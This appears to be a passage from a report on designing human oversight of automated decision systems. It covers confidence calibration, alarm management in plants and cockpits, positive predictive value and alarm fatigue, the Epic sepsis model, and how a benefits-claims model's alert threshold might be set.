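### Confidence scores and calibration

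A mode display can't show whether an output is wrong, so many designers show how confident the system is instead. The NRC's guidelines call for this in systems that advise operators. They suggest a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), along with the reasons for the estimate.

A confidence score is only useful if it is calibrated. This means that, among all the outputs to which the system assigns a certain confidence, the share that is correct equals that confidence. Of all the recommendations with a confidence of 0.9, 90% should be right. Suppose the company attaches a confidence to each of the 250 recommended refusals:

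| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 60 | 90 |

This system is perfectly calibrated. So is one that assigns 0.6 to all 250 recommendations, since 150 of them are right, but its scores don't help the caseworker tell good recommendations from bad ones. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a provider's scores will help anyone. The provider also has to show that right and wrong outputs receive different scores.

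Average calibration can hide large errors within groups. If the system assigned 0.6 to everything, it would overstate its accuracy by 40 percentage points for people writing in a second language and understate it by 17 points for everyone else. The company should check calibration separately for each subgroup in its risk analysis. It should repeat the check whenever the claims or rules change, because a system that was right nine times in ten on last year's claims may do much worse on this year's.

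Even with the scores in the table, caseworkers would face a difficult choice. Checking all 250 recommendations takes about 83 hours. If they accepted the 100 recommendations with a confidence of 0.9 unread, they would save 33 hours but wrongly refuse ten entitled families every week. The 150 recommendations with a confidence of 0.4 are more often wrong than right, so there seems to be little reason to show them. The company could use the score to decide which recommendations to withhold, and leave the number off the screen so that caseworkers can't misread it. But the ten remaining errors would be harder to find among 90 correct recommendations.

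### Do confidence and explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

Explanations are the other common substitute for a mode display. The NRC's guidelines call for a decision aid to list, on request, each rule it has applied. This works for a program that consists of written rules, because the list is a record of what the program did. A learned model has no such rules. Its explanation usually comes from a separate calculation that estimates which inputs mattered or, in a language model, from more generated text, which may not describe what determined the answer.

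Experiments suggest that the form of an explanation matters a great deal. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. Participants relied more on the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the answer included sources or the explanation contradicted itself. For the claims system, these results favour a link to the payslip over a paragraph of reasons.

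In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked participants to judge how likely each of a model's answers was to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, participants' judgements became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the most encouraging result for confidence displays. But the study measured what people believed, and a caseworker who doubts a recommendation may still accept it if she is behind on her daily target.

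Confidence displays can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. In a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI displayed, and the effect could persist after they stopped working with the AI. A caseworker who sees a system display 95% confidence may therefore become surer of her own reading of the file, which makes her a weaker check on the system. The shift in participants' confidence was smaller when they learned immediately whether each decision was right.

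None of these experiments tested trained officials who decide real cases over months, so they are a better guide to what could go wrong than to how large the effect will be in an agency. They still give the company reasons to prefer a short statement with a source, such as "Income read from payslip 2: 3,600 euros", to a fluent justification, and to be wary of displaying percentages. Immediate feedback is harder to provide, because the agency can show each caseworker how appeals against her refusals ended only weeks later, and only for claimants who appealed.

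## Alarm management in plants and cockpits

An alarm has to reach an operator who is busy with something else, so it interrupts her. Engineers in refineries and chemical plants have found that an operator can handle only a few such interruptions, and their alarm standards consist largely of methods for limiting the number of alarms.

### What counts as an alarm

ISA-18.2 is the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA). ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report that supplements the standard, repeats its definition of an alarm as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A message that needs no response is therefore not an alarm. Nicholas Sands, co-chair of the committee behind the standard, adds in Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing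 alarms* that an alarm must indicate a problem, not a normal condition, and that the operator must have a defined response to carry out "in minutes, not days".

Many messages fail these tests. "Tank 4 is full" describes a normal condition if someone has just filled the tank on purpose. "Pump 2 is due for service next week" belongs in the maintenance schedule. "Pump 2 has failed and the spare has started" requires no action from the operator at that moment. The control system can still log all three.

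The rule is strict because each needless alarm makes the others easier to miss. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), which covers the controls of a particle accelerator, warns that a badly designed alarm system can create more problems than it was meant to solve.

### Two control rooms with too many alarms

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

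The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. In 1981 the US nuclear regulator published the first edition of NUREG-0700, its guidelines for reviewing control rooms.

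On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Over the next five hours, the operators tried to keep one unit running while flammable liquid built up in it. As at Three Mile Island, the control system showed the wrong position for a valve. It indicated that the valve was open when it was shut, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The liquid overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

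In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, according to the HSE's investigation report, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nearly nine in ten of the system's alarms had high priority, although many only gave information, so the priorities didn't help the operators choose which alarms to deal with first. According to the case page, the screens also gave no overview of the process, and the operators should have shut the unit down.

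The lessons that IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws from the accident include that plants should document the operator's response to each alarm and have no more alarms than one operator can effectively monitor. Both ideas recur in the later standards. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014. The second edition of IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) notes in its introduction that investigators of major incidents have often cited ineffective alarm systems as contributing factors.

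### The ten stages

IEC adapted its standard from ISA-18.2, so both use the same life cycle. Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard* lists the activities in each stage. For a plant with a low-level alarm on a tank of cooling water, they would look like this:

- Philosophy: the plant's managers write down what counts as an alarm, how to set priorities, who is responsible and which targets apply.
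- Identification: engineers collect possible alarms, for instance from a risk analysis or an accident report. The low level is one candidate.
- Rationalisation: a team that includes operators examines each candidate against the philosophy, and either rejects it or records its cause, consequence, response and priority.
- Detailed design: engineers decide how the alarm behaves and what the operator sees and hears.
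- Implementation: technicians install and test the alarm, and the operators receive training.
- Operation: the alarm is in service, and operators respond to it and take refresher courses.
- Maintenance: technicians repair the level sensor and test the alarm periodically. While they work on it, the alarm is out of service.
- Monitoring and assessment: engineers measure how often the alarm occurs and compare the whole system's figures with the targets.
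- Management of change: nobody adds, alters or deletes an alarm without authorisation and a record.
- Audit: reviewers periodically check whether people follow all these procedures.

A new plant normally starts with the alarm philosophy. An existing plant can also start with monitoring or an audit, which will show where its alarm system is worst. The results then feed back into the earlier stages. According to ISA, this process has to continue because a system that follows good practice may still perform badly when it goes into service, and a good one can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change.

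Audit and monitoring can reach different results. A plant could meet every numerical target for a month even if its operators changed alarm settings without telling anyone. Its monitoring report would look fine, but an audit should find that the changes were not authorised.

### A complete record for one alarm

Rationalisation produces one record for each alarm. According to ISA, the team must determine the alarm's setpoint (the value at which it sounds), consequence, operator action, priority and class, among other things. A complete record for the tank might read as follows (the plant and its numbers are invented).

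| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Low level in the cooling-water tank |
| Setpoint | 50% (the normal level is 70%) |
| Likely causes | Supply valve stuck shut, supply pump stopped, or a leak |
| How the operator confirms it | Compare the flow into the tank with the flow out |
| Consequence of no response | At 20% the outlet pump draws in air and fails, and production stops for a day |
| Required response | Open the reserve supply; if the level keeps falling, shut the unit down |
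| Time available | 30 minutes, at the fastest expected fall of one percentage point a minute |
| Time the operator needs | 15 minutes |
| Priority | Medium, for moderate damage with 30 minutes to act |
| Class | Ordinary, with a test once a year |
| Design | Sounds after 60 seconds below 50% and clears at 52%; the system suppresses it when technicians have drained the tank |
| Decision | Keep it, and delete the alarm for low flow into the tank, which calls for the same response |

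The setpoint follows from the other entries. The pump fails at 20%, the operator needs 15 minutes, and the team wants another 15 minutes in reserve, so with a fall of one percentage point a minute, the setpoint is 50%. A setpoint of 30% would give the operator only ten minutes, and the team would have to raise the setpoint or automate the response.

The consequence entry stops at the failed pump. The team could add that the unit overheats, the automatic shutdown also fails, and there is an explosion, but almost any alarm can end in an explosion if enough other things go wrong. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp (2016) warns that such reasoning skews priorities towards critical. VanCamp works for Emerson, which sells alarm systems, and is a voting member of the ISA committee.

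The 60-second delay and the two-point gap between the levels at which the alarm sounds and clears prevent chattering, in which an alarm repeatedly switches on and off because the level hovers around the setpoint. Deleting the low-flow alarm prevents a single fault from setting off two alarms. A stopped pump, for example, can set off three alarms, one each for the pump, the low flow and the low pressure.

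### How many alarms one operator can handle

VanCamp gives the targets that plants commonly take from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate for one operator | One to two new alarms per ten minutes, with 12 an hour as the most that is manageable |
| Alarm floods | Less than 1% of the time |
| Split between priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |
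| Standing alarms (active for more than 24 hours) | Fewer than five on any day |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | No more than about 1 to 5% |

At the maximum rate of two alarms in ten minutes, an operator has five minutes to notice each alarm, find the cause and respond. ProcessOnline's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* attributes the limit to the time an operator needs to respond effectively, and reports that many control rooms average one alarm a minute.

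The figures are based mainly on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, not on experiments. VanCamp says that more human-factors research is needed to validate them, and advises plants to survey their own operators and study past disturbances before choosing targets.

Under EEMUA's definition, an alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten new alarms in ten minutes and continues until fewer than five arrive in a ten-minute interval. If the two operators at Milford Haven divided the alarms equally, each received about 125 per ten minutes.

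An average alarm rate can hide floods. In one of VanCamp's examples, the operator received an average of 16.5 alarms an hour, not far above the target. But the rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 an hour the rest of the time. The system must therefore have been in flood about 9% of the time, against a target of less than 1%.

The priority split applies to the alarms operators actually receive. Of 200 alarms a day, 160 should be low priority, 30 medium and 10 high. If most were high, as at Milford Haven, operators could no longer use the label to decide what to deal with first.

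Standing alarms fill the screen and make new ones harder to see. Siemens (2021), another vendor, attributes them to ineffective corrective action, broken or idle equipment, and alarm limits that suit only one operating state. Suppressing a standing alarm takes it off the list without fixing the cause, so IEC 62682 has a clause on monitoring for unauthorised suppression. The operator may also shelve an alarm, which means silencing it temporarily under rules that require a record and a list of everything shelved.

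Fixing the ten most frequent alarms is often the quickest way to improve an alarm system. In many systems, those ten account for about 80% of the alarms an operator receives, so repairing a few sensors and correcting a few setpoints can greatly reduce the total.

VanCamp took these targets from editions that have since been replaced. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is the current edition of ISA-18.2, and ISA has begun work on a third. The second edition of IEC 62682 made only minor technical changes, according to IEC, and its contents page still lists average alarm rate, alarm floods, standing alarms and the priority split. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, and Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) describes it as updated and restructured, with new material on remote sites.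 The targets are probably still in the current editions, but anyone writing one into a contract should check it against the current text.

### Warnings, cautions and advisories

Pilots can't stop the aircraft to work through a list of alerts, so cockpit rules rank alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon it must act. CS 25.1322, the European specification for alerts in large aeroplanes, defines three categories. The examples are typical but not part of the rule.

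| Category | The crew must know | The crew must act | Colour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | The aircraft is about to hit the ground |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | One of several hydraulic systems has failed |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green | A backup component has failed |

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. If several occur together, the alerting system must rank them within each category where necessary, so that the crew hears a warning about the ground before a less urgent one. An alert must stop when the condition that triggered it ends.

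The rule also requires designers to prevent alerts that are inappropriate or unnecessary at the time. During take-off, many aircraft hold back less important alerts, typically from about 80 knots until the aircraft is several hundred feet up. A pilot who brakes hard at high speed because of a chime about a minor fault may run off the end of the runway, a much greater danger than the fault. If the crew silences an alert because the alerting system itself is faulty, the cockpit must clearly show that the alert has been silenced.

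A plant team works out an alarm's priority from severity and time together. Cockpit categories usefully show urgency directly, so a pilot who sees amber knows she can finish what she is doing first. Advisories may require no response, so they would often not meet the plant definition of an alarm. Cockpit designers can include them because an advisory doesn't have to interrupt anyone.

### A record for an alert about a benefits claim

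The draft European standard on oversight includes alert-triggered intervention among its measures. A provider that relies on alerts should be able to complete a rationalisation record for each one. In the claims system, one alert comes from a fixed rule that compares the stated income with the payslips. Another, the recommendation to refuse, comes from a model score. The score is a claim's rank among that week's 10,000 claims, so the system recommends refusing the 250 claims that score 0.975 or higher.

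| Field | Income and payslips disagree | Score of 0.975 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The two figures differ by more than 5% | The claim is among the top 2.5% of the week |
| Likely causes | Three months' income entered as one, a misread scan, or a new job | Cannot be filled in |
| How to confirm it | Open the payslip beside the form | Read the whole file |
| Consequence of no response | The claim waits, and an entitled household gets its money late | The same if the claimant is entitled; little harm if not |
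| Required response | Ask the claimant which figure is right, correct it and decide | Decide from the documents whether the claimant is entitled |
| Time available | Until the next payment date | Until the next payment date |
| Basis for the setpoint | Smaller differences rarely affect entitlement | The number of claims that caseworkers have time to check |

The company has nothing useful to put in the cause field. It could write that the claim resembles claims the agency refused in the past, but this is true of all 250 claims and gives the caseworker nothing to look for. Listing the inputs that raised the score would not help either, because an input can raise the score without being a reason to refuse anyone.

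The condition is also doubtful. Because the score is a rank, the system will produce 250 recommendations even in a week when every claimant is entitled. A plant engineer would not put an alarm on the warmest 2.5% of pumps, because it would sound even in a healthy plant. The company could instead base the recommendation on an estimated probability of ineligibility, so that weeks with fewer ineligible claimants would produce fewer alerts. How often those alerts were right would still be a separate question.

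For a flagged claim, the response can only be a procedure. An alarm response such as "open the reserve supply" corrects a known fault, but "decide from the documents" is what the caseworker would do with any claim. The company must not write "refuse the claim", because that would turn a request to check into an instruction.

Besides the consequence field, the record should include the consequence of acting on a false alert, which the plant record doesn't have. An operator who opens the reserve supply needlessly wastes some water, so the plant team worries mainly about missed alarms. But a caseworker who acts on a wrong recommendation takes away a family's income. For the payslip rule, the consequence of a false alert is an unnecessary letter to the claimant, and for the score it is a wrongful refusal. The company can set the priority by how badly a wrong decision would affect the household,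 because a high score doesn't mean that a lot is at stake.

Neither message is an alarm by Sands's test of minutes rather than days. Both belong in a work queue, which the caseworker goes through in order of priority without interruption. The model can still be useful there, since it may pick out ineligible claims that no written rule would find, and a vague reason for looking at a file is more acceptable in a queue than in a pop-up window.

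Alerts about the system as a whole are easier to justify. Suppose caseworkers approve 220 refusals in a normal week, or 44 a day, and at three in the afternoon the program counts 130 for that night's post. A senior caseworker could receive this alert:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | 130 refusals are due to go out tonight, against a normal 44 |
| Likely causes | A lower threshold, a new model version, a faulty data import, or caseworkers approving without checking |
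| How to confirm it | Look for changes since yesterday and open ten of the refusals |
| Consequence of no response | Entitled families may receive refusal letters |
| Consequence of acting on a false alert | Correct letters go out a day late |
| Required response | Hold the post, and have caseworkers check the refusals again |
| Time available | Three hours, until the post goes out |
| Priority | High |

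Completing this record doesn't require knowing which claims are wrong. At 20 minutes each, 130 proper checks take more than 43 hours, but five caseworkers have only 37.5 hours between them in a day, so some of the refusals can't have had a proper check, whatever the cause. In cockpit terms this is a caution, because the senior caseworker must know at once but has some time to act.

The alarm-rate targets for plants can't be applied unchanged to caseworkers. Each caseworker receives 50 of the 250 recommendations a week, or one every 45 minutes, well within the limit of two per ten minutes. At that limit, a caseworker would receive 450 recommendations a week and need 150 hours to check them. Four recommendations in ten minutes would give a caseworker 80 minutes of work, but they would not count as a flood under EEMUA's definition. The agency needs a limit in minutes of checking per caseworker,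 based on measured times.

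## Alerts that come from a probabilistic model

Engineers could calculate a setpoint for the cooling-water alarm because a sensor measures the level and they know the level at which the pump fails. If the alarm is false, a technician can usually repair the sensor or lengthen the delay.

Nobody can measure ineligibility in the same way, so the claims system estimates it from how closely a claim resembles past ones. Some eligible people, such as a seasonal worker who applies after her best month, give the same answers on the form as ineligible people. The model will flag some of these eligible people even when it works as designed, so there is no faulty part to replace. The company can only choose how many false alerts to accept in return for missing fewer ineligible claims.

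### How often an alert is right

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of ineligible claims it flags), its false positive rate (the share of entitled claims it flags), and the base rate (the share of all claims that are ineligible).

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

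The numerator is the share of all claims that the model flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not. Suppose the company is considering two thresholds for an early version of its model, which is weaker than the one that recommends 250 refusals a week. The agency receives 10,000 claims a week, of which 200 are ineligible.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
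|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Ineligible claims flagged | 160 | 120 |
| Entitled claims flagged | 490 | 98 |
| All flags | 650 | 218 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 55% |
| Ineligible claims missed | 40 | 80 |
| Checking time at 20 minutes a flag | 217 hours | 73 hours |

When entitled claims outnumber ineligible ones 49 to 1, a model that catches 80% of ineligible claims and wrongly flags only 5% of entitled ones will still be wrong in about three of every four flags, because 5% of the entitled claims is a larger number than 80% of the ineligible ones.

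If the model caught all 200 ineligible claims at the same false positive rate, only 29% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 80% of them but its false positive rate fell to 1%, 62% of its flags would be right. When the condition is rare, reducing false positives improves the accuracy of flags far more than raising sensitivity does.

The positive predictive value can also fall even if the model doesn't change. If clearer instructions halved the number of ineligible applicants, the higher threshold would produce 60 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only 38% of flags would be correct. Providers should therefore always state the base rate when they quote a positive predictive value.

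### How people respond to frequent false alerts

The medical alarm standard uses the term "alarm fatigue" for the result of too many needless alarms. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* describes it as a desensitisation of staff, accompanied by delayed, inadequate or absent responses.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions needed action in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward. The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. The times below are estimates from their statistical model.

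| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Response in intensive care | Response on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the raw data, the delay did not affect every response. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses on the ward reached half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than after fewer than 30. But a quarter of the alarms waited more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes after fewer than 30 needless ones. The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were, and a very sick child may both set off more alarms and leave the nurse less time to answer them.

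A larger study did not confirm the short-term effect. It covered 551 hours of care by 38 nurses, during which 11,745 alarms sounded and only 50 needed action, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4. They also responded sooner to patients whose earlier alarms had needed intervention (5.5 minutes, compared with 10.7 for other patients).

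Plausibly, nurses learn over months which alarms to believe, so two more hours of noise change little. In that case, the agency should keep alerts of different reliability apart. If the payslip alert, which is nearly always right, shares an icon with a model flag that is right a quarter of the time, caseworkers will probably learn to distrust both.

Laboratory experiments from the 1990s, which Bonafide and colleagues cite, found that people quickly learn to ignore false alarms or respond to them more slowly. One experiment concerned "probability matching", the habit of following a device about as often as it is right, which could also lead caseworkers to accept 60% of recommendations at random. If caseworkers treated flags this way and chose at random which to check, they would find fewer ineligible claims at the lower, more sensitive threshold. They would check 25% of the flags and find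 about 39 ineligible claims, compared with 55% and about 66 at the higher threshold.

A nurse who is tired of alarms does nothing, but a caseworker has to clear each flag. Alert fatigue will therefore produce wrongful refusals if confirming the refusal is the quickest way to clear a flag, and payments on claims that should have been refused if paying is quickest. The company determines which error occurs when it designs the buttons.

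### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a model that alerts too often is a sepsis model used in US hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. It scores patients' risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

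In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a test on data other than the developer's own, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports a sensitivity of 33%, a false positive rate of 17% and a positive predictive value of 12%. With sepsis in about 7% of stays, the formula above gives the same 12%. The alert threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

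Even the correct alerts often came too late to be useful. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 183 of those involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one such patient. Sánchez points out that doctors and nurses could hardly have noticed how poor the model was, because they see alerts one patient at a time.

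The two sides disagreed about what the model should predict. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The claims company must also decide what its model should predict. If it counts every past refusal as an ineligible claim, wrongful refusals that nobody appealed will make its model look more accurate than it is.

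The number of alerts can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, but the study did not measure accuracy.

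In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had adapted it to their own data. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures, and it beat the old version at every site.

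Most of its alerts were still wrong. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, but only 20% of its alerts were right, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85. Oregon's alerts were right more often because sepsis was more common there, affecting 6.4% of the patients counted in the study, compared with 1.8% in Cleveland.

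The number of false alerts per true alert also depends on whether one counts patients or predictions. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the general version, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays. When they counted each patient once, by their highest score, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24. Nurses' experience is closer to the second figure. If the claims system rescored open claims every night, the company would also need to count alerts instead of claims.

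Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient after the first. The two 2026 studies disagree on whether they should. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they note that it can't make them more accurate. In the preprint by Tuttle and colleagues, muting for eight hours cut the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that this happens because an early false alert mutes a later correct one. Their result comes from one regional network, but any provider that adds a mute function should test the system with it switched on.

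### Who should set the threshold

Moving the company's early model from the higher threshold to the lower one adds 432 flags, of which only 40 (9%) are right. The 25% average makes this easy to miss. The move would be worthwhile only if missing an ineligible claim were at least 9.8 times as bad as flagging an entitled one (392 extra false flags divided by 40 extra correct ones). A ratio that high may be justified for sepsis alerts, because a false alert takes some of a nurse's time and a missed case can be fatal. It is hard to defend at the agency, where the move would lead to about 314 more wrongful refusals a week if caseworkers accept 80% of wrong recommendations, as in the earlier examples.

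The provider can't make this choice alone, because the right threshold depends on the site. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer than 60%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* finds the same need for local thresholds across several of Epic's prediction tools.

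The agency should not have full discretion over the threshold either. A manager with a savings target has a reason to lower it, while the harm falls on families who have no say. Staff time also limits how low the threshold can go. Checking alerts at the lower threshold takes 217 hours a week, and the five caseworkers have 187.5 hours in total.

The company could share the choice of threshold with the agency in a way that fits Article 14(3). It would publish a table like the one above for every threshold it allows, with separate figures for each subgroup, and block all other settings. Before going live, the agency would run the model silently on its own claims, have experienced caseworkers decide a sample of them without seeing the scores, and recalculate the table. A senior caseworker who isn't responsible for the budget would then choose the threshold and record the reasons. The company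 also has to accept that there may be no allowed threshold that is good enough, in which case the agency should do without the flags.

### Errors that raise no alert

All of this concerns alerts that somebody sees. Alarm practice includes methods for handling false alarms, alarm floods and dead sensors, but none for a model that is wrong with high confidence. The caseworker sees no flag when such a model misses an ineligible claim, and gets no warning that the model is wrong when it recommends refusing an entitled family.

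People can also become less careful when the model gives no alert. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in practice may be smaller.

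Developers offer several methods for revealing silent errors. The payslip mistake, which accounted for 60 wrong recommendations per week before the company changed the form, is a useful test for each.

An out-of-range detector works like the tested-range mark on the caseworker's screen, but raises an alert when a claim is too unlike those the company used to build the model. It can catch a new type of employment contract or a form in an unfamiliar layout. It would miss the payslip mistake, because an income of 3,600 euros is ordinary. If 100 claims a week were truly unusual, and the detector caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise 575 alerts with a positive predictive value of 14%. Checking those alerts would take more hours than the whole team has.

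A simpler version is a fixed rule that ignores the model's output when an important input is missing. Epic recommends discarding scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because these early scores vary too much. In the 2026 validation, this rule excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of patients with sepsis, depending on the site. For those patients, the hospital had no reliable score before the sepsis began. Withholding an unreliable output is sensible, but somebody then has to watch the cases the model no longer covers.

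A second model can check the first, and a caseworker can review the claims on which they disagree. This works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. If the second model reads the same form, it will also get 3,600 euros, and the caseworker may take the agreement as confirmation. A second model that reads only the payslips would disagree, so the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of algorithm.

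Two models can also share a flaw in what they are trained to predict. Sánchez describes an audit of a US health programme whose algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, the algorithm selected too few Black patients for extra care, and a second model trained on spending would have agreed with it. When the auditors simulated selecting patients by a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

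Prediction sets replace a single answer with a list of answers that the system can't rule out. To build them, the company takes claims that the model has never seen and whose correct outcome is known. It records the probability the model gave each correct answer and sets a cut-off that 95% of these probabilities meet. For a new claim, the system keeps every answer whose probability meets the cut-off. If both "entitled" and "ineligible" remain, a caseworker decides without a recommendation.

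The method guarantees that about 95% of the sets contain the right answer, provided the new claims resemble the old ones. This guarantee holds only on average. Since 98% of claimants are entitled, a system that always answered "entitled" would meet it without finding any ineligible claims. The guarantee also allows 500 wrong sets in 10,000 claims, and all of them could be for the 1,000 people who write in a second language. The company can calculate separate cut-offs for ineligible claims and for each group, but it needs enough claims with known outcomes in each. In the payslip case, the model would probably give its answer a high probability, so the set would contain only "ineligible" and caseworkers would see no sign of uncertainty.

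Reviewers who sample at random don't have to guess where the errors are. About 12 of the 50 recommended refusals in the senior caseworker's monthly blind review would involve the payslip mistake, and a caseworker who opened the payslips would soon see the pattern.

Sampling is much less reliable for detecting rare errors. The current model makes no recommendation on 9,750 claims a week, and 50 of these are ineligible. A weekly sample of 100 would contain none of them in about 60% of weeks. If the number of missed claims doubled, the agency would expect to find four in a month instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The agency can draw more claims from small or high-risk groups, but each extra claim takes 20 minutes to check.

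The reviewers also have to work out the correct answer for each case without relying on the system. In the 2026 validation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the figures leave out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. An agency that checked its payments only against appeals would have a similar gap, because people it wrongly pays do not appeal. Sampling also estimates how often the system fails but does not correct claims outside the sample. The other families with the same payslip mistake get their money only if the agency reviews past refusals once it has found the pattern.

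## How much time the overseer has to react

Noticing an error only helps if there is still time to prevent the harm. The benefits agency's refusal letters go out every night, so a caseworker who realises in the morning that she misread a payslip the day before can no longer stop the letter. Engineers treat this as a budget. The time available runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment the harm occurs, and it has to cover everything the person does in between:

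Time available ≥ time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + margin

Designers tend to count only the time it takes to act, because it is the easiest to measure. An overseer can press a stop button in a second but may need an hour to work out that someone should press it.

### How nuclear plants show that there is enough time

US rules require nuclear plants to protect the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely after a fire, for instance with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Some plants ask permission to rely instead on people, who would walk to a valve and turn it by hand. NUREG-1852, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), helps staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judge such requests.

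The guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if it succeeds in only one of three attempts. It is reliable if different crews succeed nearly every time under varying conditions. To show both, the plant goes through four steps:

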